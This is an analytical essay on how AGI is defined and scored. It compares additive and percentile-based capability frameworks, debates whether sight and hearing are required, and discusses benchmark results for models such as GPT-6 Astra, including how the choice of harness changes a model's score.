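A system that relies on other people's perception could fail when nobody has yet made the observation it needs. Sminchisescu describes science as a loop in which observations raise questions, theories suggest what to look for, and new observations correct the theories. A machine with no access to new evidence can contribute ideas to this loop but cannot check them. The evidence does not have to be pictures or sound, however. A chemist can send a text-only system a list of temperatures, and the system can reply with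 the next experiment to run. The system needs a way to request observations and receive the results, much like the two-way channel that Turing wanted between teacher and pupil.

Neither paper defends the modality claim. Kataoka and colleagues present vision as one possible path to general intelligence, either alongside language or independently of it. Sminchisescu writes that higher cognition does not depend on any single sense, and that what matters is contact with the world that is rich enough to constrain what a system learns. He even allows that a system might be very good at abstract reasoning with little grounding in the senses.

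### Tasks that need eyes or ears

Some tasks need a particular sense, but fewer than one might think. In the white paper, Deva Ramanan points out that most demonstrations of walking robots, including those that do backflips, use no vision. The robots rely on signals about the positions of their joints. People also find the right key in a pocket by touch. Ramanan has heard roboticists call vision the least important sense for a robot, but he disagrees because vision carries so much information about the physical world.

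Other tasks involve sight only because of how somebody presents them. A mathematics problem in a photograph is the same problem when a person reads it aloud. A blind student could follow the geometry lesson if the teacher named the angles instead of pointing at them. A description works less well for a tangled set of pipes, and a description of a friend's remark may miss the sarcastic tone that changes its meaning.

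In *Concepts is All You Need*, Peter Voss and Mlađan Jovanović (2023) propose a "Helen Hawking" model of AGI, a powerful mind with very limited senses and dexterity. They think a highly effective AGI could make do with the view of a computer screen, some text or sound, and control of a mouse and keyboard. They concede that such a system might lack a direct sense of depth, which blind people get through touch and hearing. Voss's company has been building a system along these lines, so he has a stake in the proposal.

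Their machine would fail at many things that most people do easily, such as catching a ball. But if failing visual tasks makes the machine less than generally intelligent, the same standard should apply to Saunderson, unless there is a reason to excuse blind people and not the machine. One possible reason is that a blind person learns the shape of a room by walking around it with a cane, while a text-only machine has to wait for someone to describe it. That would justify testing whether a system can find out what it needs to know by whatever means it has, but it would not justify requiring a camera.

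## How do definitions of AGI score a system with strong and weak parts?

Anyone who scores general intelligence has to decide how much a missing ability should lower the score. A system may prove hard theorems but forget each conversation when it ends, or reason well but be unable to see. Two research groups have proposed detailed ways to score such systems. One adds up points for ten abilities, including sight and hearing. The other compares a system with a sample of adults on ten faculties and does not add up the results.

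### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the range of mental abilities that a well-educated adult has, and at least as much skill in each. Its list of abilities, which leaves out physical skills, comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed that theory by analysing a century of mental tests to find which scores rise and fall together. Each ability is worth ten points, and a score of 100 counts as AGI.

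| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a new puzzle | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Remember which picture went with which word | 2 | 4 |
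| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story after two days of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Sight | Find a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Transcribe speech over noise | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Say quickly which of two numbers is larger | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from sight and hearing, which Hendrycks and colleagues treated GPT-4 as lacking. Another two came from working-memory tasks that involve pictures, and 13 came from mathematics and reasoning together.

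Most points depend on passing a threshold. Speech recognition is worth four points. A system earns two if it makes no more errors than people do on clear recordings (5.83% of words) and two more if it also matches them on harder ones (12.69%). GPT-5 got all four. Visual reasoning is worth two points, which a system earns only if it reaches 80% on every test in the group. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports results on part of one of these tests, which measures spatial reasoning. GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024, GPT-5 scored 70.8% a year later, and people average 88.9%. GPT-5 still got no points for visual reasoning, so the improvement added nothing to its total.

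Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He and Hiscott thought that ordinary engineering would fix most of GPT-5's weaknesses, and that only long-term memory storage needed a breakthrough.

The score of 57 is for a model from August 2025. A year later, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd expected GPT-5.4 with a good harness to score higher, especially on memory, but still below 100. He also doubted that a score of 100 would be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to test.

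GPT-5 got no points for adaptation, the ability to infer an unstated rule from feedback and drop it when the rule changes. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this ability to ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and the AGI Society has since reported that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Models still struggle with vision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find easy, and 73% of the wrong answers were in visual perception. A 2026 model would therefore probably score well above 57 and still lose points on vision, but nobody has published the full profile.

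### Working around a missing part

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for ways in which strength in one ability hides a weakness in another. A model that cannot store new memories may still seem to have them if its developer puts everything relevant, such as an entire codebase, into the text it processes at once. This works for a task that takes an afternoon but becomes expensive, and they expect it to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Similarly, a model that often invents facts can use a search engine, which hides both its unreliable recall and its lack of any lasting memory of the user's own affairs.

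Some definitions of AGI require a system to recall a story in a new session, after other experiences, and with external tools such as search turned off. These rules keep the scores interpretable, but they are strict, since many people with poor memories manage well with a diary.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that the ten abilities are "deeply interdependent". Following a film takes sight, hearing and working memory. Recognising an object in a picture takes sight and knowledge, and advanced mathematics takes mathematical skill and on-the-spot reasoning. They compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its worst components. Khoja and Hiscott similarly write that a system is "arguably only as strong as its weakest link".

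The engine comparison fits poorly with a score that adds up points. Ten points for mathematics make up for zero points for memory in such a score, but an excellent fuel pump does not make up for a missing piston.

### One profile, several totals

If the overall score were the score for the weakest ability instead of the sum, GPT-5 would get 0, because it has no points for long-term memory storage. GPT-4 would also get 0, so the score would show no improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

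The geometric mean is a compromise between the sum and the weakest score. It is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, so a single zero still makes the result zero. But when a score is near zero, a small change in it can change the result a lot. If GPT-5 earned one point out of ten for memory storage, its sum would rise from 57 to 58 and its weakest score from 0 to 1 out of 10. Its geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 49 out of 100, making a tiny improvement in memory look like half the distance to AGI.

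At a score of exactly 100, all these rules agree, because a system can reach 100 only by getting full marks for everything. They disagree about every lower score. A total of T guarantees only that each ability has at least

T − 90

points, or none if the result is negative. A score of 57 therefore guarantees nothing about any particular ability. Even a score of 95, the threshold in Khoja's forecast, guarantees only half marks for each. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this. Their own example is a system that scores 90 but has no long-term memory, which they say would suffer from a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole cognitive profile along with the total.

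The equal weights are another weak point. If an evaluator who cared most about school subjects gave knowledge, literacy and mathematics 20 points each and split the other 40 equally among the remaining seven abilities, GPT-5 would score 74. If the evaluator instead gave 20 points to each of the two kinds of long-term memory and split the other 60 equally among the remaining eight abilities, GPT-5 would score 48. Because GPT-5 has full marks on two abilities and zero on another, changing the weights could produce any total from 0 to 100.

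Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to reward breadth and because nobody knows how much each ability matters in an AI system, though they accept that other weights could be reasonable. That uncertainty is a fair reason not to favour any ability on the list, but the way the list is divided also affects the weights. Long-term memory has two entries and so counts for 20 points, while planning is one item within reasoning and counts for one point.

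### What sight and hearing cost

A flawless system that worked only in text would lose the 20 points for sight and hearing, so it could score at most 80. It would also lose points elsewhere, because other abilities include tasks with pictures or sound:

- 8 points for working memory, for sounds, images, video and combinations of these
- 2 points for reasoning, for puzzles shown as images
- up to 4 points for memory storage, for remembering faces, voices, films and diagrams
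- 2 points for memory retrieval, for naming pictures and sketching quickly
- 1 point for knowledge, for recognising famous people and songs
- 1 point for speed, for drawing with a mouse

Subtracting these 18 points leaves 62. Sight and hearing therefore affect up to 38 of the 100 points, almost twice the total of their two entries. The text-only system would still score five points higher than GPT-5, which can process images and sound.

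Taken literally, the same scoring would put a blind adult who was perfect at everything else below 80, with ten points lost for sight and about a dozen more for picture tasks in other categories. If the weakest ability set the score, the adult would get 0. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the framework for machines and do not propose to grade blind people with it. But a rule that gave a zero to Nicholas Saunderson, the blind Cambridge mathematician, would not be measuring general intelligence.

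An evaluator also has to decide whether abilities from different systems can count toward one score. If ten programs were each perfect at one of the ten abilities and useless at the rest, each would score 10, but taking the best score for each ability would give 100. Khoja and Hiscott report that a start-up, Sesame AI, had far better voice models than the large AI companies, and that Anthropic's Claude models invented facts far less often than GPT-5. A total that combined Sesame's voice, Claude's lower rate of invented facts and GPT-5's mathematics would be higher than 57, but no available product would have all three strengths. The AGI Society makes a similar point about GPT-6 Astra, which formalised and checked OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion. A stronger internal OpenAI model produced the proof, so it is weak evidence of what Astra could have found alone.

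| Scoring rule | GPT-5 | Flawless text-only system | Ten programs with one ability each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the ten scores | 57 | 62 to 80 | 10 each |
| Take the weakest score | 0 | 0 | 0 each |
| Take the best score per ability, then add | 57 | 62 to 80 | 100 together |

Each rule implies some of the four claims about what general intelligence requires. All of them imply the insufficiency claim, that skill at one subtask does not show general intelligence. A program that only transcribed speech, however well, would get about four points out of 100. Requiring a score of 100 also implies the modality claim, that a system must see and hear. Below 100, seeing and hearing add points to the sum but other abilities can replace them, while the weakest-score rule still requires both. Adding the ten scores of a single system implies the one-system claim, but pooling the best scores from several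 systems does not. None of the rules, by itself, requires a system to use its abilities together, as the joint-use claim does.

### A profile without a total

Google DeepMind published its own framework in March 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, draw on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science for eight basic faculties:

- perception, taking in information from the senses or from text
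- generation, producing text, speech and actions
- attention, focusing on what matters
- learning, acquiring new knowledge and skills
- memory, storing and retrieving information
- reasoning, drawing valid conclusions
- metacognition, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse

Burnell and colleagues add two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, that use several basic ones together. Hendrycks and colleagues give response speed ten points, but Burnell and colleagues don't count it as a faculty. They want testers to measure it separately because it partly depends on hardware.

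To evaluate a system, testers would first give it many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so the system has not trained on them, and an independent party should check them. The testers would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they would calculate the share of people the system beats on each faculty. A system that beat 640 of 1,000 people on reasoning and 120 on attention would be at the 64th percentile for reasoning and the 12th for attention.

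Burnell and colleagues do not add up or average the results for the ten faculties, but they do explain how to read some profiles. A system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten should do well in many settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

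Most adults would fail a test that required above-median scores on all ten faculties, although it seems to require only typical ability. If the ten scores were independent, only 1 person in 1,024 would pass. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be larger. If scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, about as strongly as separate mental tests do in people, 1 in 11 would pass. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly acknowledge that 100 on their own scale describes a highly proficient person, not simply anyone with a college degree.

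So far the DeepMind framework has no results, and its published profiles are for imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues say that attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition lack good tests, and that many existing tests are public and may have leaked into training data. They also want testers to report the uncertainty in each score, since a system can give very different answers to the same question.

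Burnell and colleagues are more flexible about sight and hearing than Hendrycks and colleagues. They write in a footnote that a system may not need every modality to behave intelligently, although each extra one probably helps. They count text as a form of perception and require an AGI to understand a passage at least as well as a person reading it on a page, which a system could do without a camera.

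This flexibility is hard to reconcile with how Burnell and colleagues read profiles. Perception is one of their ten faculties, and they say that a system that lags behind people on any faculty lacks the generality of human intelligence. If testers average visual, auditory and text tasks into one perception score, a text-only system will almost certainly fall below the median. If they count only the modalities the system has, it may score near the top. Burnell and colleagues don't specify how to combine tasks, so testers must decide whether an AGI has to be able to see.

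They are also more explicit than Hendrycks and colleagues about joining the senses. Their list of perceptual abilities includes *multi-sensory integration*, combining information from several modalities, and they propose to measure it for each combination. With n modalities, the number of combinations of two or more is

2ⁿ − n − 1

Text, images and sound can be combined in four ways, counting every combination of two or more, and adding touch makes eleven. Testing each combination separately is worthwhile because one score for "multimodal ability" would hide a weakness like Gemini 2.5 Pro's at matching sounds to pictures.

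### Are people the right template?

Both frameworks treat human ability as the standard. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a mistake because human intelligence is not general. They write that evolution made people good at what survival required, and that we feel general because we cannot perceive our blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since a program running on an ordinary computer can easily beat him.

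Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a definition of AGI should be consistent, set a feasible goal, and allow people to measure progress toward it. They reject Hendrycks and colleagues' definition as unnecessarily narrow and as inconsistent, because it claims generality but aims only at human abilities. They would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to outdo people at anything important that people do, and can also fill gaps where people lack the ability. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks.

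Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that LeCun's side confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every possible environment. They hold that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

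That reply is correct, but it does little to weaken the case for the scoring. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose humans as the standard because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, and a score out of 100 can measure closeness to that example whether or not anyone calls human intelligence general. Measuring adaptability would still require someone to decide which tasks are important and how to weigh fast learning of one against slow learning of another.

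The argument is stronger against the list of abilities. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory comes from studying how people differ. Analysts identify an ability when some people score higher than others on a group of related tests. This method can miss an important ability if every healthy adult has it to about the same degree. The list may therefore leave out much of what makes all people intelligent, and a machine could lack some of it.

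Hendrycks and colleagues depart from the human template by giving three points for generating images and short videos, which most people cannot do without tools. They defend this as a measure of imagination and an important part of general intelligence in the modern era. Burnell and colleagues call their list of abilities a starting point. They expect some features of human thought will turn out not to matter for machines, and note that AI systems already have abilities people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers.

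### Separate scores and joint use

Someone could accept the abilities and their weights but still object that ten separate scores do not show whether a system can use its abilities together. Judging by its task descriptions, *A Definition of AGI* gives about six of its 100 points to tasks that explicitly link modalities, such as matching a voice to a name or answering questions about a film. A system that failed only these tasks would score about 94.

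Hendrycks and colleagues answer that many other tests also combine abilities, because the abilities depend on one another. This is true, but it makes the separate scores harder to interpret. Khoja and Hiscott describe a reasoning test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. The best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got the puzzles as text rather than pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore test this kind of reasoning in both forms and give two points for each. A model that fails only the picture version loses points under reasoning, although the fault is probably in its vision or in the connection between vision and reasoning.

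Burnell and colleagues address this more directly with composite faculties and tests for each combination of modalities. They also say companies should test a finished system on the actual work it will do, since scores on separate faculties cannot replace such a test. But they still define a profile by faculty, so two systems with identical profiles could differ in how well their parts work together.

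Testers could look for that difference by comparing a system's score on a joint task with its scores on the parts. Suppose a system transcribes 95% of a teacher's questions correctly, reads 90% of the diagrams and solves 90% of the geometry problems given as clean text. If the steps fail independently and nothing corrects the errors, it should answer about 77% of the questions in a real lesson. It would do better if it used the diagram to work out a mumbled word, and worse if it lost information between its parts.

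## What do tests of whole systems measure, and where does one system end?

Researchers can test several abilities at once by giving a system a complete task, such as filing an expense claim or winning an unfamiliar game. A system that lacks one of the necessary abilities, or combines them poorly, will fail to finish the task. But an AI model usually runs alongside other programs, so the researchers also have to decide which of those programs count as part of the system.

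### Jobs, coffee and degrees

The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test that measures progress by the share of ordinary jobs machines can do acceptably. The coffee test, credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee, which involves finding the machine, the coffee, the water and a mug, and working out which buttons to press. The AGI Society lists both tests among the older proposals, along with a robot student test. Harnad's Total Turing Test, which requires a robot to match people in everything they do, is the most demanding of this kind.

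These tests are easy to understand but hard to run and score. A robot that finds everything and then floods the counter fails the coffee test, as does one that never gets through the door. Another limitation is that Nilsson's employment test doesn't require one system to have all the abilities, since a thousand machines that each do one job would score as well as one machine that does a thousand jobs.

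Something like the employment test has already happened. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on why people hesitate to call GPT-6 an AGI, mentions an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco. The shop lost $62,000 in four months, and the AI fell behind on the rent and granted leave indiscriminately. Many new shops run by people also lose money, so the loss alone shows little. The late rent is more revealing, because paying on time only requires remembering the date and acting on it.

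### Games without instructions

Newer tests are easier to repeat. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small computer games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games, of which 25 are public. The foundation keeps the rest private to make it harder for developers to train their models on them.

On each turn, the agent receives the game as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do, which object it controls or how to win. It has to experiment, notice what changes, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Nothing moves while the agent is thinking, so quick reactions don't help. Later levels combine what the agent learned in earlier ones.

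ARC-AGI-3 therefore tests whether an agent can use several abilities together, although it involves only one kind of input. The score for each level depends on how many moves the agent makes:

level score = (moves a successful human player needed ÷ moves the agent needed)²

If the human player needed 20 moves and the agent needs 40, the agent scores 25%. The foundation stops an agent once it has used five times as many moves as the human, when finishing the level would earn only 4%. Only moves count, so an agent can think for any length of time between them. Later levels count for more, and a cap prevents one lucky shortcut from inflating the total.

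The paper says that people can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person may not solve all of them. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished it, so the 100% pools the successes of many players. The human move count, however, comes only from players who completed the level, which makes it a fairly demanding standard.

In March 2026 the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Results* page shows how quickly the best score changed. The earlier tests in the series, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, are static puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples.

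| Model | Listed in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.0% |

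Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on the still puzzles but 70 points apart on the games. Evidently, a model that can work out a rule from prepared examples cannot always decide which experiments to try and act on the results. The page does not list the set-up used for each score, so some of the gap may come from the software around the models.

People also disagree about which ability the games mostly test. The designers meant them to test reasoning and kept the pictures simple. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game alone but 97.1% with a harness containing a hand-made strategy, so the model could evidently read the grid. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that performance on the test depends on perception, not planning. That paper deals partly with a competition whose agents run without internet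 access and so cannot call a large model on a company's servers. Both views could be right about different systems, since a small model may misread a grid that a large one reads easily.

### An afternoon at the computer

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, describes a test of ordinary computer work, with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The agent receives screenshots of a real desktop with working copies of services such as email, banking and team chat. It responds with clicks, typing or short programs.

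In one task, the agent has to submit a travel expense claim. It reads the company's guidelines, picks the right amounts out of messy receipts, matches them with bank charges and finds the employee's details in an old report. An email may arrive partway through and change what the agent has to claim. If the documents conflict, the agent should ask the user. Another AI model plays the user and is given a limited set of facts.

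When the agent finishes a task, the testers check the state of the computer against a list of about 27 checkpoints. The *strict* score is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, and the *partial* score gives credit for the checkpoints it passes. The strict score is much harder to raise. An agent that passed each checkpoint 95% of the time, with independent errors, would complete only about 25% of tasks with 27 checkpoints.

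In the benchmark's first tests, in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a partial score of 54.8% and a strict score of 20.6%. With that partial score, it would have completed only about one task in 11 million if its errors had been independent. Its errors were therefore concentrated in some tasks, while it did others well from start to finish.

The same model had scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, whose tasks take a person about two minutes. In OSWorld 2.0, no model in the comparison by task length completed any of the longest tasks, which take a person more than 163 minutes. The researchers found that agents usually clicked and wrote code competently. They failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check their work. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from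 and repairing mistakes. This is strong evidence for the insufficiency claim, since agents that were good at the separate steps still failed at the job.

The website Steel.dev has collected later results.

| System | Partial score | Strict score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | Run by the benchmark's authors |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Run by Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
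| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not listed | OpenAI's own run on a subset that works offline |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Run by its developer, also a co-author |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic's own run, with changed tasks and grading |

The ranking depends on the score. Simular Sai ranks above Claude Opus 5 on the partial score but below it on the strict one. Steel.dev ranks systems by the partial score, while Epoch AI charts the strict one. An employer would care more about the strict score, because an expense claim with one wrong amount will probably be sent back. The partial score is more useful to a researcher who wants to see whether models are improving.

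A test of office work does not necessarily test vision, even though the agent receives pictures. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to programs, and often did not need to find a button on the screen. This is sensible, and people who can program do the same. The result shows what GPT-5.5 can get done by any method, but it is weaker evidence that the model can see.

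### The case of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, after leaders of NVIDIA and OpenAI declared that AGI had arrived, the AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra's results with the tests that researchers had proposed for AGI. The society began by noting that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

Astra's clearest success was on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation had defined beating the test as matching human efficiency on games the system has never seen, and Astra did this with one of the two harnesses the testers used. Astra also scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

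Astra fell well short of a full score on other tests, with 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam (a set of professional tasks), 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Most of these figures come from OpenAI. They don't show that Astra failed to reach AGI, because nobody has established what score on each test would be enough.

The Society had no direct results for Astra on some of the older tests. It marked Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test "Prior GPT evidence", meaning that the evidence came from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test asks whether a system can produce something that its designers cannot explain from its design. Modern networks meet that condition too easily, because their makers cannot trace how the networks arrive at most of their outputs.

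Using earlier models' results is also hard to reconcile with the Society's own warning that one model's feat does not count as another's. An earlier model's success makes it likely that Astra would also pass the imitation game, but only testing Astra would confirm it. A later model can also be worse at some tasks, for instance if its developer trained it to say openly that it is an AI.

The Society says researchers have not directly evaluated Astra on several of the proposed dimensions of intelligence. The Society's list of benchmarks beyond text includes robots that work in varied surroundings, machines that make scientific discoveries and self-driving cars. Astra has no body, so the coffee test could examine Astra only together with a robot. The result would depend partly on the robot's hands and on the software that turns Astra's instructions into movements.

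The Society also included a test by Miles Brundage and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI claims. The test has ten very different tasks, and success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Allowing two failures is a reasonable compromise between adding up points and requiring every ability.

The length of task a system can complete also depends on how reliably it must succeed. Huxiu reports that Astra can complete tasks of about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but only tasks of about 70 minutes with an 80% success rate. Someone who hires a worker for a day's job usually wants a success rate well above 50%.

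ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls Astra's results meaningful progress but says that the foundation is "not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that even a full score would not prove AGI. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. In the expense claim, by contrast, a new email can change the goal. By November GPT-6.2 had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, so the test can no longer distinguish the best models, but the foundation's reasons for caution still apply.

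### Why one model got two scores

ARC Prize gave Astra two scores because it ran the model in two harnesses. The standard harness is minimal and treats every company's models alike. In it, the model can pass written notes to itself from one turn to the next, but it loses the hidden reasoning behind its last move. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's features to keep the model's reasoning between turns and to condense long conversations.

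| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Keeping the reasoning helped much more than increasing it. Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort and no adapter. Using the adapter also cost less, probably because the model did not have to work out the game again on every turn.

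In the standard harness, Astra did worse with low reasoning effort than with none. This may be because a model with no hidden reasoning has to reason in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. A model that reasons briefly in private may write down only its move, so its reasons for the move are lost.

Astra handled the standard harness partly by inventing a shorthand for its notes. In one game it recorded the lengths of mechanisms, the positions of controls and a sequence of planned moves in a few characters each. Huxiu points out that Astra discards each notation after one game, so it does not build up a language across tasks.

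OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher when the harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels in OpenAI's harness.

The choice of harness soon caused confusion. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% score, and news reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the site had itself published this comparison. The fair comparison uses the standard harness for both models. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% there, still a very large improvement on Sol's 7.8%.

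But TNW's headline goes too far. If the harness alone had produced the score, Sol should have done about as well with the same kind of help, but its score only tripled. Reaching 99.9% took both the adapter and a model as good as Astra.

### What counts as help?

Burnell and colleagues, whose DeepMind framework scores ten faculties, argue that testers should examine the whole system, including any tools built into it. Modern AI products come with instructions, tools and sometimes other AI models. Outsiders often cannot tell how these parts fit together, and the parts may be impossible to separate. Testers who scored only the model would also learn little about how the product behaves in use. Burnell and colleagues add that the human brain consists of connected systems with different functions, and nobody insists on testing only one of them.

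They admit that, awkwardly, a model then seems to become more intelligent whenever somebody improves its harness, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory. Burnell and colleagues recommend deciding case by case which tools to allow.

The calculator comparison does not fit the Provider Adapter very well, because a calculator supplies answers the person did not work out, while the adapter gives Astra its own earlier reasoning. The people who played the games could remember why they had made their previous moves, so the adapter made Astra's conditions closer to theirs. Testing Astra with the standard harness is more like testing someone with severe amnesia who is allowed a notebook.

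ARC Prize still has a good reason to use the standard harness, since it puts every company's models under the same conditions. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to win with only that harness. In April its policy was to use no special harness for official scores, but since the Astra results it has said it will report both scores and label them clearly.

Some harnesses give a model much more than its own memory. A harness with a hand-made strategy raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness. Much of the intelligence behind the 97.1% belonged to the people who wrote the strategy.

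ARC Prize also ran Astra in an advanced harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle fights and predict the guards' patrols. Astra designed these tools itself, so they reflect its ability more than the hand-made strategy reflected Opus's. But human players had no computer to program, so ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

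A useful rule is to count a harness as part of the system if the system uses it unchanged from task to task. The adapter counts, since it would work the same way on an expense claim, and so does a general tool for running programs. A strategy that somebody wrote for one kind of game does not count.

### One system or several?

The AGI Society applied the one-system claim when it refused to credit Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof because a stronger OpenAI model had produced it. But if the two models had worked together on the proof from the start, it would be less obvious that they should count as separate systems.

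Marvin Minsky described the human mind as a society of many simple agents, none of them intelligent alone. If he was right, general intelligence has always come from a group, so being made of separate parts does not rule it out. A similar recent hypothesis, known as *patchwork AGI*, is that general intelligence may first arise in a network of specialised AI agents that pass work to one another, even if no single agent is general.

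The two ideas differ in how closely the members are connected. Minsky's agents share a body and a life, and none of them could do a job by itself. The agents in a patchwork could belong to rival companies, serve different customers and exchange only requests and results. Together they could still do a great deal, as a city does, but people don't usually say that a city has a mind.

Three conditions together give a reasonable test of whether a collection of programs is one system:

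- *Shared memory*: the other parts can use what one part finds out without having to discover it again.
- *Shared goals*: the parts work towards the same result, and a part will abandon its own subtask if that no longer helps.
- *Joint use without a human link*: nobody has to carry results from one part to another.

All three conditions come in degrees. Suppose a friend leaves a voice message saying that her flight lands at 6:40 and asking for a lift, and the phone's owner has a dentist's appointment at five that day. On a phone with separate apps, one app can transcribe the message, another shows the calendar and a third estimates the driving time. If the owner has to copy the landing time from one app to another, the phone meets none of the conditions. The owner puts the facts together and uses the apps as tools.

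An assistant that reads the message, checks the calendar and the traffic, and answers that there is just enough time does much better. It would count as one system even if a conversational model passed the harder reasoning to a second model, as OpenAI's GPT-Live does. But one system can still combine its abilities badly, for instance if the second model gets only a transcript of the message.

A model with a calculator and a search engine also counts as one system, although only the model has goals. The calculator helps the model as a pen helps a person do arithmetic. The memory condition is harder to meet. In the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, only Astra's notes connect it to its earlier turns, so one can ask whether it is the same system on the fiftieth move as on the first. The adapter makes this link much stronger, but if the system keeps nothing from one game to the next, its memory lasts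 only as long as the task.

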